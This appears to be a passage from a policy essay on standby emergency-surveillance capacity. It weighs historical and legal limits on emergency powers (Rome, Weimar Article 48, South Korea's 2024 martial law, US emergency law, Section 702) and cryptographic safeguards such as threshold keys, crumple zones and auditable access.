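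On November 13, 2024, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed that the hackers had stolen customers' call records from several companies and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that was subject to court-ordered requests from law enforcement. In December the White House counted nine American phone companies among the victims. By August 2025 the FBI said the campaign had reached at least 200 American organizations and 80 countries. CISA's director said her staff had first noticed the intruders on federal networks, before anyone understood the breach at the phone companies.

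The confirmed facts do not show a repeat of the Athens affair. In their statement, officials did not say that the hackers used the wiretap systems to start their own taps, and the hackers could have intercepted calls through other parts of the networks. Just reading the police requests could still be very useful to a foreign spy service, because it might learn which of its agents the FBI had discovered. A full public explanation became less likely in January 2025, when the new administration dismissed every member of the federal board investigating the breach.

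Critics of key escrow, in which a third party keeps spare copies of encryption keys for the police, have long predicted this kind of break-in. The main implication for standby capacity is that anyone skilled enough to break in can use it too. Even a government that trusts all of its likely successors might build a system that a rival ends up using.

### Central systems, scattered systems and pooled data

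*From Democracies to Autocracies*, a 2026 study by Jeba Sania, Marta Ziosi and Fazl Barez, gives reasons to doubt that dividing a surveillance system among many owners makes it safer. The study compares six AI systems from six countries at ten stages, from the first idea to the present day.

Moscow's Sfera is among the most centralized of these systems. The city introduced it as a convenient way for metro passengers to pay with their faces. As of 2022, police had reportedly detained 141 residents for taking part in protests after Sfera identified them. Shortly before major holidays, police also arrested people who had protested in the past but had done nothing new. A Russian law on biometric data exempts the security services, so few institutions could object.

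The American company Flock Safety makes a network of license plate cameras used in more than 6,000 cities. Police departments, businesses and homeowners' associations run their own cameras and own the data. This prevents any single official from turning the whole network against the public, but also from shutting it down. Users have to record why they search the data, though many give reasons too vague to audit. The study also reports that informal sharing lets federal agencies get around state laws.

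Involving more people can therefore make abuse harder or easier, depending on whether it needs all of them or only one. An unlawful order that needs a hundred people to comply is easy to block. But if any one of 100 camera owners can open the shared data, and each has only a 5 percent chance of granting an improper request, the chance that at least one agrees is about 99 percent. Pluralistic security needs independent actors who can block one another, and the owners can't do that when each can open the shared data alone.

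Governments can also combine data that agencies collected separately. In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to remove barriers to sharing unclassified data. The next month the Internal Revenue Service, which must keep tax records confidential with limited exceptions, agreed to help Immigration and Customs Enforcement find people by their addresses. The immigration agency asked about roughly 1.28 million people, and in August the tax agency supplied about 47,000 matches. In November 2025 a federal judge blocked further sharing after finding that it probably broke the confidentiality law.

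Opposition to pooling data continues in the Netherlands, ninety years after Methorst and Lentz described their paper human. *We are not our data, but we are treated as if we are* (2026), by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, criticizes the Dutch government for accepting the drawbacks of centralized data for the sake of efficiency. The group worries mainly about people who don't fit the system rather than about tyranny. It also points out that officials can now learn a great deal about someone without involving that person, which makes misuse harder for its victims to notice.

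### The problem of selected cases

These cases are well known because something went wrong, so they show how misuse can happen but not how often. Seltzer and Anderson list ten cases of misused population data, six of them connected with the Holocaust, and warn that the twentieth-century cases they studied may not be typical. Denmark had kept local population registers since the 1920s, yet nearly all of its Jews survived the German occupation, most by escaping to Sweden. Many other countries have run such registers for decades without a known atrocity, and few people write about those registers.

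*From Democracies to Autocracies* is similarly limited because it examines features that help authoritarian use and leaves those that restrain it for later work. One of the six systems it covers, Amsterdam's SlimmeCheck, which searched for welfare fraud, was dismantled after audits found bias. The city had built the system itself and let outsiders evaluate it, but a single example can't show whether this openness led to the shutdown.

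A system with a clean record may also have been misused without anyone discovering it. Suppose 40 systems ran for years with no known misuse. If the systems were independent and outsiders would have noticed every case, the true rate of misuse could still be as high as 7 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If outsiders would have noticed only half the cases, the rate could be as high as 14 percent. Even half may be too optimistic, since the census disclosure took 64 years to surface.

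### Why some contact-tracing apps stayed within their limits

Comparing similar systems under the same government is more informative. When the Mainz police searched Luca's data, Germany also had an official contact-tracing app, the Corona-Warn-App, which the government had launched in June 2020. Both apps were subject to the same data protection law. From April 2021 the official app also let people check in at venues by scanning a code, but it stored those check-ins only on the user's phone, so the police had no central database of names and visits to request.

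The app detected contacts between people using a system designed by Apple and Google. Each phone broadcast a random code over Bluetooth and replaced it every 10 to 20 minutes. Nearby phones stored the codes they received for two weeks. A user who tested positive could choose to upload the keys that had generated their own codes. Every other phone downloaded those keys and checked for a match itself, so the central server received no record of who had met whom.

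Storing contact-tracing data on the phone gave only partial protection. Singapore's TraceTogether, like Germany's Corona-Warn-App, kept its records there, encrypted them and deleted them after 25 days (Balakrishnan, *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data*, 2021). Police could still get them by ordering someone to hand over a phone or token (Bloomberg, *Singapore Used Contact Tracing Data in Case Involving Murder*, 2021). Singapore's Health Ministry held the key that linked the stored codes to registered users, and no German authority had such a key. A detective who seized a phone running the Corona-Warn-App might have learned where its owner had checked in, but nobody could have used the random codes from other people's phones to identify them by name.

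Outside pressure helped as well. Germany first preferred a design with a central server but dropped it in April 2020, after privacy researchers objected and Apple declined to change its phones to support such an app. Two private companies, Apple and Google, thus limited what an elected government could build, which protected privacy in this case but was hardly a democratic check. Their system had flaws too. In 2021 researchers found that Android phones were writing the codes into a log that some preinstalled apps could read, and Google issued a fix.

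Seltzer and Anderson say the ultimate safeguard is not to collect or keep data that link a person to a vulnerable group. The Dutch removed religion from their population register soon after the war. Researchers running a sensitive survey used a foreign location to store the file that linked names to answers, where domestic courts could not order its release.

All of these protections work by making some information impossible to obtain. The German app could warn people without revealing to the authorities whom it had warned, so health officials learned less about where infections were spreading. A standby capacity could use the same approach for narrow tasks, such as alerting people near a chemical leak. But its main purpose would be to help the police find out who is building a weapon and where, and any system that can do that can also be used to find the people at an opposition meeting.

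## Do legal limits on emergency powers hold?

The safety of a standby capacity depends partly on legal rules about who may activate it and for how long. Lawmakers have written such rules for more than two thousand years, and an emergency clause in a constitution is the oldest form of standby capacity. The clause has no effect until someone invokes it, and then one person or body gains powers that nobody holds in normal times. About nine in ten national constitutions now contain such a clause, and 99 governments declared emergencies in the spring of 2020.

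### The Roman dictatorship

In the Roman Republic, two consuls shared the highest office for one-year terms. In a crisis, the Senate could ask them to name a dictator, who took command for at most six months. The legal scholar Ackerman (2004) explains in *The Emergency Constitution* that a consul could not appoint himself, so he had good reason to resist the request unless the danger was real. Nobody could renew the dictator's term. A dictator had the power of life and death, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not judge civil cases or start an offensive war.

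Ackerman counts about ninety Roman dictators in three hundred years. None stayed in office past six months or named another dictator at the end of his term. The most famous is Cincinnatus, who in the traditional story left his farm in 458 BC, rescued a trapped army and resigned after 16 days. Ninety overstates the number of real tests of the limits, because the Romans appointed some dictators only to hold an election or perform a ceremony, and historians wrote down the earliest stories centuries after the events. Even so, dozens of men seem to have given up enormous power on time.

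The Romans stopped appointing dictators after 202 BC. When the Senate wanted to crush the reformer Gaius Gracchus in 121 BC, it instead passed a decree urging the consuls to see that the state came to no harm. The decree had no time limit, and the consul who acted on it decided for himself what it allowed. According to Plutarch, 3,000 people were killed.

Rome revived the title of dictator in 82 BC, after the general Sulla had won a civil war and taken the city with his army. A new law gave him the office with no fixed term, and he published lists of enemies whom anyone could kill. He resigned within about three years. Julius Caesar held the office for 11 days in 49 BC, then received it for ten years in 46 BC and for life in 44 BC, weeks before senators killed him.

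Niccolò Machiavelli argued in his *Discourses* (book I, chapter 34) that the office of dictator did not cause Caesar's tyranny. He wrote that a man with a loyal army could have taken power under any title, while dictators whom the Romans chose lawfully and for a short term had always served the republic well. Sulla's career supports the first claim, since he controlled Rome before he became dictator.

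Machiavelli also argued that every republic needs something like a dictatorship. Ordinary procedures are too slow for sudden dangers because several officials have to agree. A republic with no lawful way to act quickly must either obey its laws and fall, or break them to survive. Breaking them for a good reason is harmful too, because people get used to it and later break them for bad reasons. This resembles Bostrom's argument for building a system calmly in advance. The decree of 121 BC is decent evidence for it, because the Romans had let the dictatorship lapse and then improvised a replacement with fewer limits.

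Machiavelli thought lawful appointment was not enough to prevent tyranny. His example was the decemvirs, ten men whom the Romans freely elected in the fifth century BC to write a code of laws. The other magistrates stepped aside while they worked, and the ten became tyrants. He considered a dictator safer, partly because the consuls, the tribunes and the Senate stayed in office and could watch him.

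Ackerman doubts that a modern state could copy the Roman dictatorship. Consuls were aristocrats who had to step down within a year anyway, but modern leaders are professionals who have spent their lives pursuing high office. It would also be odd to replace an experienced prime minister with a temporary dictator just as the crisis became most dangerous.

### Article 48 of the Weimar constitution

Under Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution, the president could use emergency powers without anyone else appointing him to do so. When public order was seriously endangered, he could take the measures he considered necessary. He could use the army and suspend seven basic rights, including free speech, free assembly and the privacy of letters and phone calls. He had to inform the Reichstag, the national parliament, immediately and cancel the measures if the Reichstag demanded it. The article also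 called for a statute to settle the details, but the Reichstag never passed one.

The first president, Friedrich Ebert, used Article 48 more than 130 times, often with good reason. In 1923 he relied on it during hyperinflation, communist uprisings and Hitler's failed putsch in Munich, and the republic survived. But he also used it for economic measures that parliament would normally have debated, which gave later governments a precedent for ruling by decree.

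The Reichstag's constitutional power to cancel emergency decrees failed as a check in July 1930. Chancellor Heinrich Brüning had no majority for his budget, so President Paul von Hindenburg put it into force by decree. When the Reichstag voted to cancel the decree, Hindenburg used another of his powers to dissolve it, then issued a new version of the decree before a new Reichstag could meet. In the September election, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Reichstag passed 98 laws in 1930 but only five in 1932, while emergency decrees rose from five to about 60.

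In July 1932 President Hindenburg used Article 48 of the Weimar constitution to remove the elected government of Prussia, the largest German state, which had the largest police force. He appointed Hitler chancellor six months later. On February 27, 1933, a fire destroyed much of the Reichstag building, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree suspending, until further notice, the seven rights that Article 48 allowed him to suspend. Police arrested thousands of communists and other opponents without trial.

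The Reichstag could not cancel the Reichstag Fire Decree of February 1933 because President Hindenburg had dissolved parliament four weeks earlier. When the new Reichstag met in late March, its Communist members were in jail, in hiding or abroad, and a large majority of the others voted to let Hitler's cabinet make laws by itself. The decree remained in force until 1945.

Article 48 was badly designed in two ways. Emergency measures continued unless parliament acted against them, and the president who had declared the emergency could dissolve parliament. But better rules might not have saved the republic. From July 1932 the Nazis and the Communists together held more than half the seats, and neither party wanted the republic to survive. Ackerman notes that Germany's present constitution reflects this experience. Even in an emergency, the government may hold someone without a court hearing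 for at most four days, and nobody may interfere with the constitutional court.

### Six hours of martial law in South Korea

South Korea's president can declare martial law, but he can't dissolve the National Assembly, and he must lift martial law if a majority of all its members demands it. Yoon Suk Yeol, whose opponents controlled the Assembly, declared martial law on the night of December 3, 2024.

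| Approximate time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10:27 p.m. | Yoon declares martial law on television |
| 11:00 p.m. | A military decree bans all political activity, including the Assembly's, and puts the media under military control |
| 11:50 p.m. | Helicopters begin landing special forces at the Assembly, where police are blocking the gates |
| 12:35 a.m. | Soldiers break windows and enter the main building, and staff block the corridors with furniture |
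| 12:50 a.m. | The speaker opens a session with members who have climbed the fences or slipped past the police |
| 1:00 a.m. | 190 of the 300 members vote to end martial law, and nobody votes against |
| 4:30 a.m. | Yoon's cabinet lifts martial law |

The legal text alone does not explain this outcome. In May 1980, when General Chun Doo-hwan was taking power, South Korea's constitution also let a majority of the Assembly end martial law, but soldiers kept members from entering the building to meet.

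In 2024 thousands of people gathered at the gates of South Korea's National Assembly, and many soldiers were reluctant to use force. One colonel, Cho Sung-hyun, testified that he had told reinforcements not to cross a bridge to the Assembly. The Constitutional Court later said lawmakers could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and because soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. The guardianship dilemma helped the public that night. With automated forces, or another hour to prepare, Yoon might have prevented the vote.

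A check inside the government had already failed. Yoon had to let his cabinet deliberate before he declared martial law. Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* that he called in 11 members shortly before his broadcast, and that several of them testified he simply informed them of his decision. He told nine others too late or not at all. Unlike the elected members of the Assembly, cabinet members owed their jobs to Yoon.

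The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, finding that his decree had no legal grounds and broke the required procedures. On July 9, 2026, the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year prison sentence for violating the cabinet members' right to deliberate, falsifying and destroying the official proclamation, and using presidential security forces to resist arrest. Kim adds that Yoon had also received a life sentence for rebellion, which he was appealing. These sentences came too late to stop the soldiers, but they may discourage the next president from sending them.

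### What the statistics show

Germany and South Korea are extreme cases, so they can't show how often emergencies damage a democracy. Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) covers sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016 and finds that they were 75 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. If a democracy had a 2 percent chance of starting to erode in a normal year, an emergency would raise that to 3.5 percent. Ten years of emergency would raise the chance of erosion starting at some point in that decade from about 18 percent to 30 percent.

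Their measure of erosion comes from V-Dem, a project in which more than 3,000 experts rate countries' institutions. The two researchers summarized an earlier version of their study in Good Authority's *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (2019), which reports an increase of 59 percent after allowing for factors such as economic development and inequality. The data contained 54 cases of substantial erosion or breakdown. Democracy later collapsed in 86 percent of the cases where erosion coincided with an emergency.

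It is hard to tell how much of this damage the emergencies caused. A coup attempt or an insurgency can weaken a democracy and also lead its government to declare an emergency. Leaders who already plan to weaken their opponents may declare emergencies more often than others. After the failed coup of 2016, Turkey's President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan used emergency decrees to jail more than 40,000 people and fire more than 140,000, but he had been pressuring journalists and judges for years. The experts may also rate a country lower partly because it has declared an emergency. With only 54 cases, the estimate is sensitive to how researchers set up the analysis.

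In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz examined consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Democracy declined after emergencies over domestic events that people had caused, but not after those over natural disasters. The decline is therefore probably due in part to political conflict, not to emergency powers alone. Natural disasters may also give presidents a weaker excuse for arresting opponents. Peltz also finds abuse less likely where the high court is independent and opposition parties can investigate the government.

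#### Emergency powers after natural disasters

The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt compare constitutions by how hard it is to declare an emergency and by what the government gains by declaring one. Governments declare more emergencies after natural disasters where declaring one is easier, but this difference does not appear after political turmoil. A government that fears for its survival may declare an emergency however hard the procedure is.

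They also tested whether the extra powers save lives in disasters. Their data cover up to 122 countries from 1990 to 2011, with 1,511 yearly observations of countries that suffered a significant disaster. The extra powers include dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property and censoring the press. After allowing for the number of people affected, income, type of government and other differences, they found that disasters killed more people where the constitution offered the government more of these powers. The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the pattern. Governments with more of these powers also committed more abuses, such as torture and political imprisonment, when disasters were severe.

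The researchers conclude that governments misuse disasters for their own ends. But the results were much the same whether or not a government had declared an emergency, which weakens that conclusion, because powers that were never activated are unlikely to have caused deaths. Countries with careless or repressive governments may simply also have constitutions that grant broad emergency powers. The researchers did rule out another explanation, that disaster-prone countries write more permissive constitutions. At a minimum, the study found no sign that broader emergency powers saved lives.

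#### Breaking the rules for declaring an emergency

Governments usually follow the constitution when they declare an emergency. *Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali, 2022) classified 115 of 853 declarations as unlawful, about 13 percent. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies. The rate of abuse could be higher, because a government can misuse a lawfully declared emergency, as Hitler did, or lower, because an unlawful declaration can be a harmless procedural mistake.

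They also found that emergencies were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. One possible reason is that every extra step adds a rule that a government can break. Another is Feaver's paradox of control, in which tight restrictions push people toward workarounds. A rule that requires many approvals may therefore protect the public less than it appears to, especially if an honest government can't obtain them in time.

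### Do emergency powers shrink back?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that government works like a ratchet, growing during a crisis and then shrinking, but not to its former size. New agencies gain staff and clients who defend them, and the public comes to accept what once seemed exceptional. Income tax withholding in the United States fits the pattern. Congress introduced it in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War, and employers still deduct the tax from wages.

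In *Terror in the Balance* (2007), the law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reply that nobody has shown why the process should run only one way. Once fear fades, critics of a power regain influence and governments have less reason to use it. Americans had stronger civil liberties in 2000 than in 1900, despite two world wars and the Cold War, which would be strange if every crisis caused a permanent loss of liberty. Posner and Vermeule add that a change can last because it turned out to be an improvement.

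Higgs and his critics partly measure different things. Posner and Vermeule are mainly concerned with rights, and Higgs with the size and reach of the state. People can recover their rights while the state keeps its new machinery. For example, the United States closed its last internment camp for Japanese Americans in 1946, but its wartime codebreaking services grew into the NSA. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* tentatively reaches a similar view, that terrorism is more likely to harm democracy by speeding up the growth of the state and corroding democratic politics than through emergency powers. The ratchet is therefore a more serious problem for standby capacity, which consists largely of machinery, than for brief detentions or curfews.

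Rights lost in an emergency can take decades to recover. In *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), the Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans. Ackerman recounts that no president formally rescinded the underlying order until 1976, and that Congress approved compensation only in 1988. He thinks this slow process, in which judges permit emergency measures and later regret them, may suit a country that has one grave emergency in a lifetime. But if attacks come every few years, judges will still be tolerating the measures adopted after one attack when the next occurs.

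Emergency powers can also remain in force after the emergency formally ends. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015. As it was about to expire in 2017, parliament made several of its measures permanent, including warrantless restrictions on people's movements and the closure of places of worship, according to *Permanent Emergency*. France's highest administrative court had promised the strictest level of review for such measures, but judges often applied a less strict one.

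Legal limits that apply only after an emergency is declared don't constrain governments that act without declaring one. According to a comparison by the Israel Democracy Institute, India's government issued so many presidential orders that they amounted to undeclared rule by decree. Governments can also take urgent action under ordinary statutes, as the US government did with its export-control order against the AI company Anthropic in June 2026.

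### Ackerman's rising majorities

Ackerman proposes reversing the default in Article 48, so that an emergency ends unless legislators keep voting for it. The executive could act alone for one week if the legislature is in session, or two weeks if it is not. A simple majority could then approve the emergency for two or three months. A two-month extension would need 60 percent of the votes, a second two-month extension 70 percent, and every later extension 80 percent.

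The 80 percent rule would therefore apply after six or seven months, about as long as a Roman dictator's term. In a legislature of 100 members, 21 could then end the emergency. Ackerman expects the executive to behave more mildly from the beginning because it will soon need opposition votes. He also expects some legislators to support the emergency at first, when opposing it is politically dangerous, and to use the credit this earns them to vote against it later.

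Ackerman looked at the US Congress of 2001 and 2002 to see whether enough legislators would ever vote no. That Congress passed the Patriot Act by large margins, but 115 House members voted with the American Civil Liberties Union on at least 80 percent of 15 selected issues. In the full House of 435, 88 no votes could have blocked a measure that needed 80 percent support.

He would also give minority parties access to secret information, because the executive will want to hide its mistakes and the public needs to know about them to judge whether emergency powers should be renewed. The government would compensate innocent people for time spent in detention. Judges would make sure the renewal votes took place and detainees were treated decently, but they would not have to manage the whole crisis.

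Ackerman himself raises the objection that elaborate emergency rules may encourage officials to use them, which he summarizes as "If you build it, they will come." The finding that governments declare more emergencies after disasters when declaring is easy gives the objection some support. Ackerman replies that future attacks will be too frequent for judges to handle without such rules. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, resist the premise that a crisis calls for a separate set of rules and criticize the readiness to leave the Constitution behind in times of grave peril.

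Ackerman's plan fits attacks like those of September 11 better than it fits offense dominance. He assumes that terrorists may kill very large numbers of people but can't replace the government, and that the public mainly needs reassurance until the panic passes. In Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario, the danger would not pass. After seven months, extending the emergency would require the support of 80 percent of the legislature, so 21 percent could end the monitoring that protected cities from destruction. If the danger were obvious enough to keep 80 percent in favor, the emergency would legally continue forever. Ackerman concedes that no legal structure can prevent a disaster for civil liberties if attacks become too frequent.

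### Who has to renew the power?

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless someone renews it, so it works only as well as the person or body that decides on renewal. Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president decides.

According to Goitein (2025) in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, a declaration under the act gives the president access to standby powers in 137 provisions of other laws. Some of these powers would be very useful to someone planning a self-coup, because they allow a president to shut down or take over communications facilities, freeze Americans' assets without a judge's approval and control domestic transportation.

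Each emergency expires after a year, but the president can extend it by publishing a notice. Presidents extended Jimmy Carter's November 1979 emergency over Iran every year for more than four decades. Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both houses. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an immigration case that Congress couldn't overrule the executive this way without giving the president a chance to veto, so Congress changed the act in 1985. Congress now needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to end an emergency against the president's wishes.

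The act is close to the reverse of Ackerman's plan. In the plan's final stage, a president would need the votes of 80 of 100 senators to continue an emergency, whereas under the act a president can keep one going with only 34, enough to sustain a veto. In 2019, President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had refused to fund. Both houses voted twice to end it, and he vetoed both resolutions.

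For decades, presidents rarely exploited this weakness. Goitein counts only five emergency declarations before 2019, all after sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina, excluding those used for economic sanctions, which presidents had come to treat as routine foreign policy. Joe Biden then tried to use an emergency power to cancel student debt after Congress failed to act, and the Supreme Court stopped him. Trump declared nine emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, compared with 11 in Biden's four years. The legal limits had hardly changed since 1985, so the four decades of relative restraint must have depended mostly on custom and on who held the office.

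Courts have partly made up for Congress's weakness. In 2025 Trump used an emergency sanctions law to impose tariffs on nearly every country, although, as Goitein points out, the law never mentions tariffs. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the law didn't authorize them, but by then importers had been paying them for about a year. Judges also found it easier to decide what the statute allowed than whether an emergency existed. Whether an emergency existed would be the central question if a president activated a surveillance system because of a secret threat.

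### Section 702

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act tests a stronger kind of sunset, because Congress itself has to renew it. The provision, which Congress passed in 2008, lets intelligence agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each target. McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday* that the agencies collect the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, and that the government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on this information.

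When a foreign target writes to an American, the agencies also collect the American's messages. The FBI could then search the stored messages for a particular American without a warrant. A court ruling released in May 2023 disclosed more than 278,000 improper searches, mostly in 2020 and early 2021. FBI staff had searched for people arrested during the protests after George Floyd's murder, people suspected of taking part in the attack on the Capitol, and more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

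A simple technical change seems to have reduced the searches more than any expiry date did. Until 2021, the FBI's system included Section 702 data by default when staff searched its databases. The bureau then required staff to opt in to searching that data and to get a lawyer's approval for large batches of searches. Searches for Americans fell from roughly 3 million in 2021 to about 57,000 in 2023. Some of the drop may reflect unusually large batches in 2021, but the drop came before Congress next renewed the law.

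Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. Each expiration date gave critics a chance to demand information and propose limits. In 2024, a House amendment to require a warrant for most searches of the collected data for Americans' communications failed on a tie, 212 to 212. Congress added smaller restrictions that year, but it also widened the range of companies that must cooperate.

The 2024 renewal ran until April 2026, and Congress then extended the deadline to June 12. This time the House deadlocked, and after a failed vote the surveillance authority was about to expire for the first time, according to *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Members of both parties had helped defeat a temporary extension, according to *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire* (ABC News, 2026).

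McDaniel explains that missing the deadline would not have stopped the collection. A federal court authorizes the program for a year at a time, and the law lets collection continue until that authorization runs out, so companies would still have had to hand over messages. Some lawmakers feared that companies would challenge this requirement in court and stop cooperating in the meantime, although people on both sides of the debate expected such challenges to fail.

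This grace period is useful because a dispute in Congress should not cut off intelligence gathering overnight. It also makes missing the deadline less serious, so supporters are under less pressure to accept new limits. A standby system would need a similar grace period if its sudden loss could be catastrophic. But a sunset clause that ended only the legal authority would leave the cameras and stored records in place, and a later government could restart the system with a single vote or use it illegally.

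## Can technical safeguards make misuse hard?

A government that ignores an expired law still can't read encrypted records without the keys. Bostrom therefore suggests building limits into the surveillance system itself, an approach he calls "structured transparency". Several independent parties would have to approve before the system could operate. Each official would see only the information that a decision required, with names and faces removed where possible. He thinks there may be no fundamental barrier to a system that does its official job very well and is also "somewhat resistant" to other uses, but he leaves open how likely anyone is to achieve this in practice.

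### Learning one fact without the rest

*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke et al., 2020) develops the idea into a general framework. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces rules about who may know what, when they may know it and what they may do with it. One example is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

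Most surveillance reveals far more than investigators need to answer their question. A video that shows whether a suspect was on a street also shows everyone else who was there. Once an official has a copy, no technical safeguard limits what he does with it. A government can appoint an inspector to watch the official, but the inspector then has to see the data and could misuse it too.

Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five parts:

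- Input privacy: computers can analyze footage without their operators seeing it.
- Output privacy: an official who receives a result can't work backward from it to other people's data.
- Input verification: the official can check that the footage came from a real camera.
- Output verification: an auditor can confirm that the approved analysis ran correctly.
- Flow governance: the people with a stake in the data control who may change the other rules.

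Cryptographers have tools for each part. Secure multiparty computation, for example, lets several parties calculate a joint result without showing one another their data. Trask and colleagues concede that no tool can fully solve the copying problem, since an official who sees a name on a screen can write it down. They also call the tools "morally agnostic". A system that located protest organizers and revealed nothing about anyone else would still have excellent input and output privacy.

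### Threshold authorization

Under threshold authorization, a system works only if at least k of n independent parties consent. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this in 1979. If the key to the system is a number, the builder can draw a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and give each holder one point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and read off the key. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. To require five holders, the builder uses a curve that takes five points to determine. In more careful versions, the holders unlock data jointly without ever assembling the key, so nobody can keep a copy to reuse.

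Suppose seven people hold keys and the system needs five to activate. Each holder has a 10 percent chance of being corrupt enough to approve misuse. If their corruption is independent, the chance that exactly five are corrupt is 21 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9², and adding the cases of six and seven brings the total to about 0.02 percent. But the holders also have to respond in a real emergency. If each has an independent 10 percent chance of being unavailable, activation will fail about 2.6 percent of the time because at least three holders are missing.

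If there is also a 5 percent chance that a single event puts all seven under a usurper's control, the risk of misuse rises to about 5.02 percent, more than 280 times the risk from independent corruption alone.

| Keys needed out of seven | Misuse if holders are independent | Misuse with a 5 percent chance of joint capture | Activation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.6 percent | 7.4 percent | 0.02 percent |
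| 4 | 0.27 percent | 5.3 percent | 0.27 percent |
| 5 | 0.02 percent | 5.0 percent | 2.6 percent |
| 6 | 0.0006 percent | 5.0 percent | 15 percent |
| 7 | 0.00001 percent | 5.0 percent | 52 percent |

Once joint capture is possible, requiring more keys does little to prevent misuse. Going from four keys to five lowers the total risk of misuse by about a quarter of a percentage point but makes a failed activation almost ten times as likely. Builders would do better to make joint capture less likely. Its probability would have to fall below about 1 in 5,700 before independent corruption became the larger risk.

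Joint capture is plausible, since it happened to the Soviet nuclear briefcases in August 1991. A president who appointed all seven holders could control them because they would owe the president their jobs, as Yoon's cabinet did. A hacker could also control all seven by exploiting a flaw in software they all used. Forged evidence of an emergency could persuade even honest holders to approve misuse.

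Choosing holders in different countries and professions would help, and it would also protect against an attack on the capital that killed or cut off most of them. *Security Is Not Enough* (Monteiro, 2026), a critical survey of encryption policy, describes a 2020 design by Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler that selects some holders at random. Institutions such as courts and charities first approve a request to unlock a suspect's phone. The system then picks other people's devices as "jurors", and the police have to find and physically obtain them. A plotter can't arrest the devices' owners in advance because nobody knows who they will be. Servan-Schreiber and Wheeler admit that the design fails if the police secretly coerce all the institutions or routinely silence the owners. Finding the devices would also take time, which might be acceptable for one phone but not when a city has only hours to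 act.

### Making mass searches unaffordable

Key-holders can approve a million searches as easily as one. *A Cryptographic Airbag for Metadata* (Wright and Varia, 2018) describes "crumple zones" that put a price on each search. They are named after the part of a car that gives way in a crash to protect the passengers.

Ordinary encryption uses keys that nobody could find by guessing. Wright and Varia would give each message a weaker key of its own, which a computer could find by trying every possibility at a fairly predictable cost. An investigator would first have to solve a much harder puzzle to be able to attack any message at all. Decrypting n messages then costs

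C = I + M × n,

where I is the entry cost and M is the cost per message. According to Monteiro, the designers had in mind an entry cost of hundreds of millions to billions of dollars, and between $1,000 and $1 million for each message.

The same method can protect phone records at a lower price. In Wright and Varia's hypothetical example, each record costs $8 to unlock and each person makes 100 calls a month. Monitoring one suspect then costs about $10,000 a year, and monitoring 300 million Americans costs $2.88 trillion.

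A government couldn't switch this design to full use in an emergency, because the design is meant to make full use unaffordable. It could watch 10,000 known suspects for about $96 million a year, but it could not search the whole population for an unknown bomb maker. The builders could add a cheap means of access for emergencies, but a usurper would then use it too.

The barrier may also weaken over time. If the cost of computing halved every two years, monitoring every American would cost $90 billion after a decade. In Route Fifty's *Crypto crumpling could solve the encryption conundrum* (2018), Varia recommends changing the entry puzzle every year or two, but messages already recorded would keep their old puzzles. Someone might also discover a shortcut. Preneel writes in *The Ongoing Crypto Wars* (2026) that in March 2016 the FBI paid a company $900,000 to get into a dead terrorist's iPhone.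 That September, a Cambridge researcher showed that it could be done with $100 of equipment.

A price on access also wouldn't stop anyone who can pay it. A rich foreign government, for example, could pay for access without a warrant and without anyone knowing.

### Leaving public evidence of every use

Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer (2021), in *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems*, try to rule out secret use. When the system is set up, its builders fix which warrants it will accept, for example by capping the number of targets, and how much the public will learn about each warrant. Access then works as follows:

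1. The police ask a judge for a warrant covering certain messages, and the judge approves it.
2. The police post a proof that the warrant obeys the fixed policy, together with the agreed public information, on a ledger that anyone can read and nobody can alter.
3. Users' phones read the ledger and send each new message in two encrypted forms. The recipient can open one of them. The police can open the other only if a posted warrant covers that message.

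In *Abuse-Resistant Government Backdoors*, Kaptchuk explains that the mathematics should make the master key unusable without a compliant warrant and an audit trail. A thief who stole the police's keys would have to leave public evidence to use them. A corrupt judge and corrupt police could still collude, but they would have to stay within the fixed policy, and the public would be able to see that they were using the system.

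This method can open only messages sent after the police activate a warrant. Opening older messages would require encryption that anyone can unlock by proving that a certain event has happened, in this case the publication of a warrant. Cryptographers doubt that such encryption exists in a fully general form. Green and colleagues prove that any system giving this kind of accountable access to past messages would need some version of it, and they conclude that such systems may be inherently open to abuse. This is a problem for standby capacity, because investigators with no history to search would want a sealed archive that opens only in an emergency.

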